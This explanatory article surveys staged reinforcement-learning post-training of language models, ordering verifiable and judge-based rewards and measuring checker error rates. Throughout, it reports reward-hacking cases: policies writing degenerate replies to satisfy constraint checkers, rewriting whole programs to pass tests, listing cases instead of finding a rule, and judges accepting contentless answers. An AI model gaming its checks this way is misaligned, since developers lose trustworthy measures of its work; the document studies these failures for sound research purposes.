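# Ordering Reinforcement-Learning Stages from Verifiable to Judge-Based Rewards

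## How language models are trained in successive reward stages

A large language model continues text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), drawing one, appending it and repeating the process. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way of building such a model. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model has broad knowledge but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers teach it to do so through supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect instructions with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses token by token.

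Reinforcement learning usually comes after that. The language model writes its own answers instead of copying examples, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score normally comes only after an answer is complete, and may depend, for instance, on whether the final number is right or whether a program passes its tests. The language model is called the policy, which means a rule for choosing the next token given the prompt and the text so far, and the score is called the reward.

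Developers now often run this last phase as a series of stages with different rewards, and they disagree about the order.

### One training step

One example of a prompt is "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5?" The correct answer is 40. The policy writes eight answers, which differ because it draws each token at random according to its probabilities. Suppose two end in 40 and six end in other numbers. A short program reads the last number of each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 40 and 0 otherwise.

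Training then needs to know which answers to encourage and how strongly. One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), compares each answer with the others in its group. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where rᵢ is the reward of that answer. Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct answers and lowers the probability of the tokens in the six wrong ones, in proportion to these numbers. Every token of an answer shares the same advantage. If a correct answer contains a muddled step in the middle, the update reinforces the muddle too.

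The same arithmetic gives different weights as the policy improves:

| Correct answers out of eight | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | no signal | – |

A rare success or failure has a large effect on training. When all eight answers earn the same reward, none is above or below average, so the model learns nothing from the prompt. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore put much of their effort into choosing prompts for *Rufus-Air*, an openly documented training recipe from Amazon. Before the coding stage, they draw four trial answers to each problem and drop the problems that the model solves all four times.

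In practice, each training step covers many prompts. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a recipe from the chipmaker Nvidia, uses 128 prompts with eight answers each, or 1,024 answers per update. The older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computation.

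The same formula works with rewards other than 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues use scores from a model that rates the quality of an answer. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of these scores, so a slight preference within a group can push the policy as hard as the difference between right and wrong. Suppose a judging model gives two of the eight answers 0.52 and the other six 0.50. The mean is 0.505 and the standard deviation 0.00866, so the two favoured answers have an advantage of +1.73, the same as the two correct answers in the arithmetic example.

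### Rewards from preferences and rewards from checks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came first. Researchers developed it from 2017 onwards to train simulated robots and players of Atari games, and then applied it to text summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows a broad range of written instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example responses for supervised fine-tuning and then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. The team trained a reward model on these rankings to give each answer to a prompt a numerical score. The difference between two answers' scores gives the probability that a person prefers one to the other, so a difference of 0 means 50% and a difference of 1 means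 about 73%. They then used PPO to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This last step used roughly 31,000 prompts without human labels, so the reward model's scores alone determined what was reinforced. The labellers preferred the output of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the procedure but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the response. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the acronym in *Tülu 3*, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, although other groups had already rewarded models for correct answers in mathematics. *Tülu 3* gives a reward of 10 if the response passes the check and 0 if it does not. It uses about 30,000 prompts, half of them school and competition mathematics and half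 instructions with a constraint that a program can test. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the method central. DeepSeek trained a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning, using 10,400 steps of GRPO with 16 answers per question and rewards only for correctness and format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This experimental model, R1-Zero, mixed languages and produced text that was hard to read, so the released R1 went through several further stages. DeepSeek did not use reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit such models in long training runs. The *Mellum2 Technical Report*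 (2026) gives a related reason for using RLVR alone. A program can check the answer to every prompt in its training data, so there is no reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023) introduces a simple loss that trains the policy directly on preference data, without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model.

### The KL penalty

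A policy that chases a reward can drift a long way from the model it started as. The usual brake is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, often the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. Training then maximizes

reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where the coefficient β sets the strength of the brake. The divergence is an average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. If the reference gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the policy now gives it 0.6, that token contributes ln 2, or about 0.69. A token whose probability has not changed contributes nothing.

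Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimization, in which the policy finds answers that the reward model overrates. Drift can also do damage when the reward for each answer is a simple comparison with the known solution. When Lambert and colleagues lowered β in a series of runs with this kind of reward on school mathematics problems, the policy moved further from its starting point, and its average score over all their benchmarks usually fell.

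Several later recipes weaken the KL penalty or remove it. *DeepSeekMath* set its coefficient, β, to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, which let the policy keep moving away from its starting point. Wang and colleagues set β to zero, as do Chang and colleagues in their reasoning stage. Low learning rates, and in many recipes a cap on the size of each update, still limit how fast the policy changes, but with β at zero, nothing in the objective pulls it back towards the model that the stage began with.

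### Why developers train in stages

A stage is a period of training that has its own prompts and reward and starts from the model the previous stage produced. *Rufus-Air* uses eight consecutive stages, all of which update the same parameters: supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, on coding, on instruction following, and on three kinds of tool use, and finally RLHF.

Developers train in stages, rather than mixing every kind of prompt in the same batch, mostly for practical reasons, one of which is the length of the answers. A developer has to cap the number of tokens an answer may use, and the right cap varies with the task. Wang and colleagues allow 12,000 tokens in RLHF, where they want succinct replies, and 44,000 to 48,000 in competitive programming. In mathematics they start their smaller model at 24,000, which forces it to compress rambling chains of reasoning,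 and then raise the cap to 32,000 and 40,000 so that it can work longer on hard problems. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) likewise describes three stages of mathematics training, with caps of 8,000, 16,000 and 24,000 tokens.

Scoring time differs even more. Comparing a final number with a reference takes almost no time, while a coding answer has to run against a set of tests. Wang and colleagues needed 1,172 seconds to check one batch of 128 programming prompts with eight answers each, and still needed 416 seconds when they ran the checks asynchronously. In a mixed batch, the mathematics answers would go unused until the slowest program had finished.

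Other settings also differ between tasks. Wang and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.6 in RLHF and 1.0 in mathematics (a higher temperature makes the choice of tokens more random). Chang and colleagues draw 16 answers per prompt for reasoning and 64 for coding. Using separate stages lets a team tune these settings for one task without affecting the other tasks.

Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, report that a growing number of developers train separate specialist models and merge them into one at the end. They also list recent models whose developers still train a single policy through a sequence of reward stages. The specialists may also go through stages before they are merged.

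### Which reward should come first

Answer length, scoring time and settings are good reasons to split training into stages, but they provide very little basis for choosing their order. For example, a team with one stage of mathematics and one of RLHF saves the same waiting time whichever it runs first.

Published recipes from the past year order verifiable and preference rewards differently. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes three stages devoted almost entirely to reasoning with verifiable rewards, followed by a short RLHF stage for chat and style. The aim was to get as much capability as possible from the verifiable rewards before applying preference rewards. Wang and colleagues put RLHF first because it makes the model less wordy and repetitive, so it gets further with a mathematics problem before reaching the token limit. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes stages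 that each combine rule-checked instruction following, human-preference alignment and tool use.

A developer can train on verified rewards first, on judged rewards first, or on both together, and each approach has produced a working model. There is not yet a principle for choosing among them.

One possible reason for the order of stages appears on a small scale in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, which trains on mathematics before code even though both have verifiable rewards. It does so partly because test suites, which sometimes pass incorrect programs and fail correct ones, are wrong more often than reference answers. The paper reports that training on code was more stable after a period of training on the more reliable mathematics rewards.

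Chang and colleagues extend this reasoning to the whole sequence, arguing that "reward reliability provides a practical principle for ordering stages." They put the rewards that are hardest to game first and the softer ones later, so that the policy spends less time training on rewards it can exploit. They rank rewards mainly by how easily a policy can game them in practice, and only secondarily by format. Their instruction-following stage relies partly on a language model as judge, yet it precedes two stages scored by rules and test runs. They argue that the policy already follows instructions fairly well and so has little to gain by fooling the judge. RLHF comes last because it combines a judge with an open-ended goal. The claim to be tested is that this kind of reliability should decide the order more than convenience or task difficulty.

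## What makes a reward verifiable or judge-based

To order stages by reliability, a developer needs to know what each reward measures, and the labels "verifiable" and "judge-based" leave much of this unspecified. Even when a program rewards only correct answers, the developer has to decide what counts as correct. On competition mathematics, the *Tülu 3* program first searches the response for the answer, using a standard closing phrase, a marked answer field, and the text between the last two dollar signs, which enclose formulas in mathematical typesetting. A correct solution whose answer appears in none of these places earns 0.

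Some accounts nevertheless treat such checks as exact. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write that a deterministic check "eliminates the proxy gap of learned rewards", meaning the gap between what the reward measures and what the developer wants. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes rewards from symbolic checkers and unit tests as reliable and not directly open to manipulation by the policy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from a more cautious position. They assume a true reward that the developer wants to maximize but cannot compute, and they treat reward models, rule-based checks and language-model judges alike as stand-ins for it. A stand-in can then differ from the true reward in several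 ways, which three questions bring out:

- Is there a trusted reference or test, such as a known solution, that does not come from the policy?
- Is the scoring procedure a fixed program, or is it a model's opinion?
- Is the property that the procedure checks the same as the property the developer wants?

A "yes" to one question does not guarantee a "yes" to the others, so rewards lie on a range:

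| Reward | Reference or test | Procedure | Property checked | Property wanted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match on a mathematics answer | Answer key | Program | Final answer is written as in the key | Correct solution |
| Unit tests for code | Test suite | Program | Right behaviour on the tested inputs | Correct and usable code |
| Lean proof of a wrongly stated theorem | Formal statement, with a mistake in it | Program | Proof of the formal statement | Proof of the intended theorem |
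| Word limit | Limit given in the prompt | Program | Number of words | Good answer within the limit |
| Language model comparing an answer with a reference | Answer key | Model's opinion | Same meaning as the key | Correct answer |
| Rubric marked by a model | List of criteria | Model's opinion, then a sum | Listed criteria | Good answer |
| Pairwise judgement of two stories | None | Model's opinion | Judge's preference | Good story |
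| Majority vote of the policy's own answers | None | Program | Agreement with the commonest answer | Correct answer |

### When a program does the checking

Exact match, unit tests, Lean proofs and word limits are all verifiable rewards in the ordinary sense, because someone sets the criterion in advance and a program applies it. But they differ a good deal in how closely the criterion matches the goal.

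A checker that compares text accepts "40" when the reference answer is 40 but rejects "forty". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, gives the example of "1/2" and "0.5", which are equal but do not match as text. Developers therefore make checkers convert notation, allow small numerical differences, or use algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal. These additions can cause new errors. One checker in the survey accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger.

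The program also doesn't check how the policy reached its answer, so a response that guesses 40 gets the same reward as one that derives it. Gupta and Joshi point out that whether this is an error depends on the goal. It is an error if the developer wants valid reasoning and not just correct final answers.

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they cover only some of the inputs the program might receive. A flawed test procedure can also reward code that does not do the job. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) mentions checkers that run only the tests available to the policy, and checkers that accept printed output as evidence of correctness.

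More tests would not help if the developer wants something other than correct behaviour. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to repair faulty programs and rewarded it for passing unit tests. The prompt told the model to correct the code without rewriting everything, but the trained model often rewrote the whole program. Its repairs passed the tests, but an unfamiliar program is of little use to a programmer who expected to review a small fix.

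Tests for agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software, have a similar weakness. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes automatically generated tasks in which an agent works through a graphical interface and a program checks the computer's final state. The program must return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a reference state in which the task is complete. Suppose the task is to move a meeting from Thursday to Friday, and the program checks only that Thursday is free. It meets both requirements, but it also returns 1 if the agent deletes the meeting. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a refinement step to find out whether each check captures the instruction "rather than merely agreeing with the reference".

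Lean, a language for writing mathematics, has a much stronger checker, a small core program called the kernel that checks every step of a proof. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, stress that the kernel certifies only a proof of the formal statement. Someone has to translate the original problem into that statement and can get it wrong. One problem requires an inequality and the cases in which the two sides are equal, but its formal version contains only the inequality, so a proof of the inequality alone earns full credit. Lean's conventions can also change what a statement means without any visible mistake. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers.

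Contradictory assumptions are worse. An early formal version of a problem in the benchmark CombiBench was meant to require that a number be the smallest period of a sequence. It ruled out every smaller number as a period, including 0, which is trivially a period. No number can satisfy that condition. Because anything follows from a contradiction, a prover could finish in a line or two without doing any of the intended mathematics, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

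Checking a word limit misses even more of what the user wants. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue in at most 50 words. A program can count the words almost perfectly, but it would pass the reply "Because." *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case. When a request to DeepSeek V4 Pro included the added condition that the reply contain exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and got full credit for meeting the condition. Language-model judges rated that reply 2 out of 10 as an answer to the request, compared with 9.33 for the model's reply to the same request without the condition.

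Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what the check omits. Let x be the request, c the added condition and y the reply. Then

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The last term is the same for every reply, so it does not affect which one is best. The term log p(c | y, x) measures how well the reply meets the condition, and log p(y | x) measures how natural the reply is as a response to the request alone. The program scores only the condition, so even when its count is perfect, the reward ignores the rest of what the user asked for. Adding log p(y | x) directly to the reward did not fully fix this, because the policy then learned to write highly predictable text, such as repeated phrases.

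### When a model checks, or there is no reference

A language model can replace the program that compares an answer with the reference, and can recognize that "there are forty such numbers" agrees with a key of 40. Developers commonly count the resulting reward as verifiable. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model from the Chinese company StepFun, places model-based checkers for science and mathematics questions under verifiable rewards, and Ackermann and colleagues do the same with a judge that has access to the correct answer. The classification is reasonable, since the key determines in advance what the judge must look for. But the policy's text is now part of the judge's input and can influence the verdict in ways unrelated to the answer.

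Damani and colleagues also trained a model to write fiction, which has no answer key. For each prompt, a language model chose between the policy's story and one written by a person. This reward is clearly judge-based, because the human story gives the judge something to compare with but does not define a correct story, and a very different one might be better. Even so, they label the run trained on this reward alone RLVR, while *Step 3.5 Flash* classifies pairwise comparisons with a fixed response as non-verifiable rewards. A reader who compares training recipes by their labels would put these two very similar rewards in opposite categories.

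Majority voting uses a simple program but has no trusted reference. The policy answers a question several times, the most common answer becomes the reference answer, and the program rewards every answer that matches it. Suppose the right answer is 40, but the policy answers 50 five times and 40 three times. The program gives 1 to the five wrong answers and 0 to the three right ones. With GRPO, the wrong answers get an advantage of +0.77 and the right ones −1.29, so training makes the mistake more common. Neither "verifiable" nor "judge-based" fits this reward well, because nobody fixes the criterion in advance and no model assesses quality.

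A reward can also use a reference answer without a separate program or judge to decide whether the policy's answer is equivalent to it. Gupta and Joshi describe methods that let the policy write out its reasoning and then reward it according to the probability it assigns to the reference answer. These probabilities can undervalue a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference.

### Rubrics, wrong criteria and wrong verdicts

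Rubrics come between answer keys and open judgement. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight, and a language model marks each criterion as met or not met. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, call such rewards semi-verifiable. They compute the reward as

reward = sum of the weights of all criteria marked as met / sum of the positive weights

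Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, so a response gets the maximum of 1 if it meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults.

Suppose a user asks how much ibuprofen to take for a headache, and the rubric has three criteria. The first, stating the maximum daily dose, has a weight of 5. The second has a weight of 3 and requires both advising a visit to a doctor if the headache persists and naming the warning signs that need urgent care. The third, recommending a second painkiller of the same type, has a weight of −4. One reply states the dose and mentions the doctor but names no warning signs, so it should get 5/8, or 0.625. If the judge overlooks the missing warning signs, it wrongly gives the reply 8/8, or 1.

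Another reply meets both positive criteria and adds that ibuprofen cannot harm the stomach. That claim is false and could hurt someone, but no criterion covers it. Even a judge that marks every criterion correctly would give the reply a score of 1, so the criteria are at fault.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, devised a way to tell these faults apart. To find wrong verdicts, they have three stronger models mark the same responses against the same rubric and look for criteria that the training judge credited and all three rejected. To find wrong criteria, they have strong judges compare responses with and without the rubric. If the rubric reverses their preference, it probably omits something important. The stronger models can be wrong too, so both comparisons give evidence of a fault, not proof.

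The wrong verdicts they found follow a few patterns. The judge passes a criterion with several parts when the response meets only some of them, as in the ibuprofen example. It also credits claims that the response only implies, or accepts a related idea in place of the specific one required. Wrong criteria have a different source. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than to list every way an answer could be misleading, bloated or false. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% went to checking whether claims are true or to things the response should avoid.

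Semi-verifiable rewards therefore have the weaknesses of both verifiable and judge-based rewards. Someone writes the criteria beforehand, as with a test suite, and may leave out something that matters. A model then judges whether the response meets them, and it may get this wrong, as it may when comparing two stories. Plesner and colleagues describe an ideal judge, the oracle verifier, that would return the true verdict on every criterion. They regard it as unattainable because deciding whether a response meets a criterion is itself a judgement. Even the oracle verifier would approve the false claim about ibuprofen, since it would only apply the rubric as written.

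The same distinction is useful for rewards without a rubric. A string comparison that rejects "0.5" when the key is "1/2" gives a wrong verdict, which better software can fix. The CombiBench statement is a wrong criterion, which improving Lean's kernel would not fix.

### Moving a task along the range

Whether a task's reward is verifiable or judge-based depends partly on how the developer poses the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, advises making a task verifiable whenever possible. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *OMNI-THINKER* with general-knowledge questions, which are hard for a program to score because a free answer can take many forms. They had a language model write 15 plausible wrong answers to each of 5,500 questions with known answers. The policy sees all 16 candidates, reasons about them, and writes the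 full text of its choice between two markers. A program then compares that text with the known answer. Li and colleagues report that training improved more steadily this way, with less guessing and reward hacking, than when they asked the questions without candidates.

The conversion changes the task as well as the reward. The policy now has to recognize the right answer among 16, while a user would normally expect it to produce one unaided. A policy that chooses at random is right one time in 16. The reward also still depends on a model's judgment at an earlier step, because a language model writes the wrong answers and has to make sure that none of them is accidentally correct. If it fails, the program will penalize some good answers, however exact the comparison. Creative writing kept a judge-based reward, for which Li and colleagues used a judge that compares two texts and returns preferred,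 tie or dispreferred.

A developer can also divide the constraints in one prompt between the two methods. *VerIF* (2025) uses code to check hard constraints, such as length, and a large reasoning model to check soft ones, such as style. It then combines the results into one reward. This avoids relying on a model to count words or on code to assess tone.

Not every task can be given a verifiable reward. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced a widely used set of instructions that a program can check. It acknowledges that many constraints in real requests have no easily verifiable ground truth, and that its own constraints can seem "unnatural or contrived". A developer who trains only on what a program can check may therefore get more dependable scores, but on tasks that fewer users care about.

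### Objective, reliable and unexploitable

People often use "verifiable" as shorthand for several other good qualities. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei's criteria include objective truth (everyone agrees what a good solution is), fast checking, the ability to check many solutions at once, and low noise (the check closely tracks solution quality). These properties often occur together, but a reward can have some without the others.

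A question is objective if it has a right answer that does not depend on anyone's taste. Whether an argument in ordinary prose is logically valid is an objective question, but there may be no program or reference that can settle it. Conversely, a developer could ask which of four poems is best and check the answer by exact match against an editor's choice. This check would be as simple as one for arithmetic, even though the answer key would record one person's taste.

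Reliability is how well a reward keeps tracking the intended quality while the policy trains against it. *What Broke & Why* recommends programs partly because they return the same score every time. That consistency is useful, but a program can also return the same wrong score every time. A judge with a narrow question and a clear reference can track quality better than a carelessly written test suite. The ranking by Chang and colleagues allows for this.

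Whether a policy can exploit a reward depends on the kind of error the check makes. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if it is unrelated to the content of the response beyond whether the response is correct, and systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A policy cannot learn to trigger random errors, but it can learn to trigger a systematic error that rewards bad answers, provided it produces the triggering property often enough for training to reinforce it. The string comparison that rejects "0.5" makes a systematic error that only withholds reward from a good answer. This may push the policy towards a particular notation, but it does not reward wrong mathematics.

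*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a fixed program that rewards bad answers. The task is to find a rule that predicts trains' directions from their descriptions, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". A simple checker applies the proposed rule to the given trains and accepts it if it gets every direction right. A policy can pass by listing each train with its direction, without finding any rule. A stricter checker also tests the same output on a logically equivalent version of the task, where a real rule still works but a list of individual trains fails. In controlled training runs, the simple checker led the policy to write lists and the stricter one eliminated them, although both are deterministic programs that use known answers.

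## How reliable each kind of reward is

Ordering stages by reliability assumes that developers can rank rewards by how reliable they are, and that verifiable rewards generally rank above judge-based ones. Researchers have tested this by counting the mistakes that many checkers make, and by training models on rewards with known mistakes. The results support part of the assumption, but the number of mistakes in a reward is a poor guide to how the reward will affect training.

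### Error rates and the speed of learning

Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that a checker rewards (false positives) and ρ⁻ the share of correct answers that it rejects (false negatives). If the reward is 1 or 0, a correct answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A perfect checker has a J of 1. A checker that rewards answers at random has a J of 0, and one that rewards wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones has a negative J. Only the difference between the two rates matters, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels any amount that every answer receives.

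Gupta and Joshi report error rates for three ways of checking mathematics, two of them on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Checker | ρ⁺ | ρ⁻ | J | Wrong answers among those rewarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 | 0% |
| Language-model verifier, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.502 | 55% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.588 | 9% |

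The last column assumes a policy that gets 25% of its answers right. The language-model verifier then correctly rewards 0.25 × 0.838 = 21% of all answers and wrongly rewards 0.75 × 0.336 = 25%, so more than half of the rewarded answers are wrong. AceMath-7B-RM has a similar J but hardly ever rewards a wrong answer. (Its figures may flatter it, since researchers made the wrong answers by corrupting correct ones.)

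Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J does to GRPO. If p is the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly, their simplified model gives

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the policy improves if J is above 0 and gets worse if J is below 0. When half of the answers are wrong, J/σ is 2.00 for a perfect checker, 1.80 for the rule checker and 1.02 for the language-model verifier. The policy would therefore learn at 90% of full speed with the rule checker and 51% with the language model. Given enough time, it would reach the same accuracy with either, which Rad and colleagues sum up as "rate, not fate".

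Even in this model, the difference in speed can be large. Late in training, the remaining errors shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, if the checker sometimes rejects correct answers, and in proportion to 1/t² if it never does. Cutting the errors to a hundredth therefore takes 100 times as long with false rejections and 10 times as long without them.

The model also assumes that errors are random, so the error rates stay the same throughout training. But the rate of a systematic error can change as the policy changes. Suppose a checker is perfect except that it accepts any answer containing the word "Certainly", and 1% of the policy's wrong answers contain it. J is then 0.99, higher than the rule checker's. If training teaches the policy to begin every answer with "Certainly", J falls to 0 without any change to the checker.

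J measured before training cannot show whether the policy could exploit such an error, because it reflects how often the error happens at that point, not how often the policy could make it happen.

### Programs that compare answers

Answer checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that widely used rule-based checkers often fail to recognize a correct answer written in a different format. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the answers these checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

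Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured the same weakness without having anyone grade answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break, so any rejection is a mistake. Across 307,420 verdicts, four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. Two settings of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the answer pairs. With the library's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. These figures show where checkers fail, but not how often they fail in training, because real models don't produce these rewrites equally often.

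One of the four checkers also accepted wrong answers. It allows a relative error of 0.0001, which is exactly the error in answering 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. The other three rejected every answer that was off by one.

The answer key can be wrong too. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which 16.4% of the model answers marked wrong were correct, because the key was incomplete or the comparison had failed. In a sample of database-query tasks, 62% had annotation errors.

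### Unit tests and other programs

Test suites mostly err the other way, by accepting wrong programs. HumanEval is a set of short Python programming problems. When researchers expanded its tests 80-fold, models' measured success rates fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. For MBPP, another set of Python exercises, Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that more extensive tests rejected, but on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong.

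Deliberate attacks find more loopholes in the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in software projects, an attacker allowed repeated attempts got a known-incorrect patch past the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. This figure is the share of tasks with a loophole, not the rate at which tests accept wrong answers in normal use. Test quality also depends on who writes the tests. When language models wrote new tests to close such loopholes, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the correct patch.

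*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured the share of wrong answers that three kinds of checker catch. Public tests for programming problems caught 82% to 91%. Programs that check the constraints of logic puzzles caught 35% to 56%. A language model that checked solutions to olympiad problems caught 9% to 13%.

The puzzle programs accepted 44% to 65% of wrong answers, compared with 33.6% for the language-model verifier on MATH-500. The tasks differ, so these figures aren't a direct comparison of the two methods, but they rule out a general ranking that puts every program above every model.

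### Judges

Model-based checkers tend to accept too many wrong solutions, especially when a model checks its own work. *Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning* reports a false acceptance rate of 13.8% on MATH-500 when the same model writes both the solution and the checks. The rate was 1.4% on the easiest problems and 30.8% on the hardest. A judge's overall error rate can therefore depend as much on the mix of questions as on the judge.

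Rubric judges make similar mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison of a weak judge with a panel of stronger models, which found 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives for medical rubrics, and 19.8% and 4.4% for science rubrics. AceMath-7B-RM is an exception to this tendency toward false positives.

Much larger errors appear when researchers look for weaknesses. Llama-3-70B accepted answers without any content, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, 80.6% of the time on average, while OpenAI's o1 accepted them only 6.0% of the time. Few ordinary answers look like this, so a test on ordinary answers would miss the problem. A policy in training can produce such answers by chance and then start producing them constantly.

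### Training with random errors

Training can succeed even when a large share of the rewards is wrong. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics. For 40% of the questions, they rewarded wrong answers instead of correct ones, so J was 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were right. When they reversed the rewards for 50% of the questions, J was 0 and the model learned nothing.

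Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, did similar experiments on MBPP with Qwen3 8B. They randomly reversed the results for a whole group of answers at once. When the probability of reversal was 20% or less, the final score stayed within 1 percentage point of normal training. At 30% the loss was about 2 points, and at 40% it was substantial. These are averages over a few runs on 90 test problems, and given the uncertainty, the loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points.

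At the same error rate, reversing the checker's verdicts on individual answers did more harm than reversing them for whole groups. At a 10% error rate, the best score was 0.864 with individual reversals and 0.891 with whole-group reversals, compared with 0.900 without errors. The arithmetic of GRPO suggests why. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong. If the checker reverses the whole group, every answer earns 1, so none is above average and the policy learns nothing. If it reverses only one verdict, that wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65. When a group mixes right and wrong answers, a whole-group reversal turns every advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) × A, which has the same sign as A as long as p is below 0.5.

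These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to train on a noisy reward, but there are good reasons for caution:

- **The model matters.** Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. Of the 46 studies in the survey by Gupta and Joshi that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.
- **Some models improve with almost any reward.** Lv and colleagues also rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B merely for using phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking the answer, and its accuracy passed 70%. A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from completely random rewards, against 29.1 from correct ones. It may have seen the test before: given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases.
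- **Training time is limited.** *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested "rate, not fate" on two small Qwen models with random errors in the rewards for school mathematics. The gap in accuracy persisted even when the researchers sampled many more answers per question.
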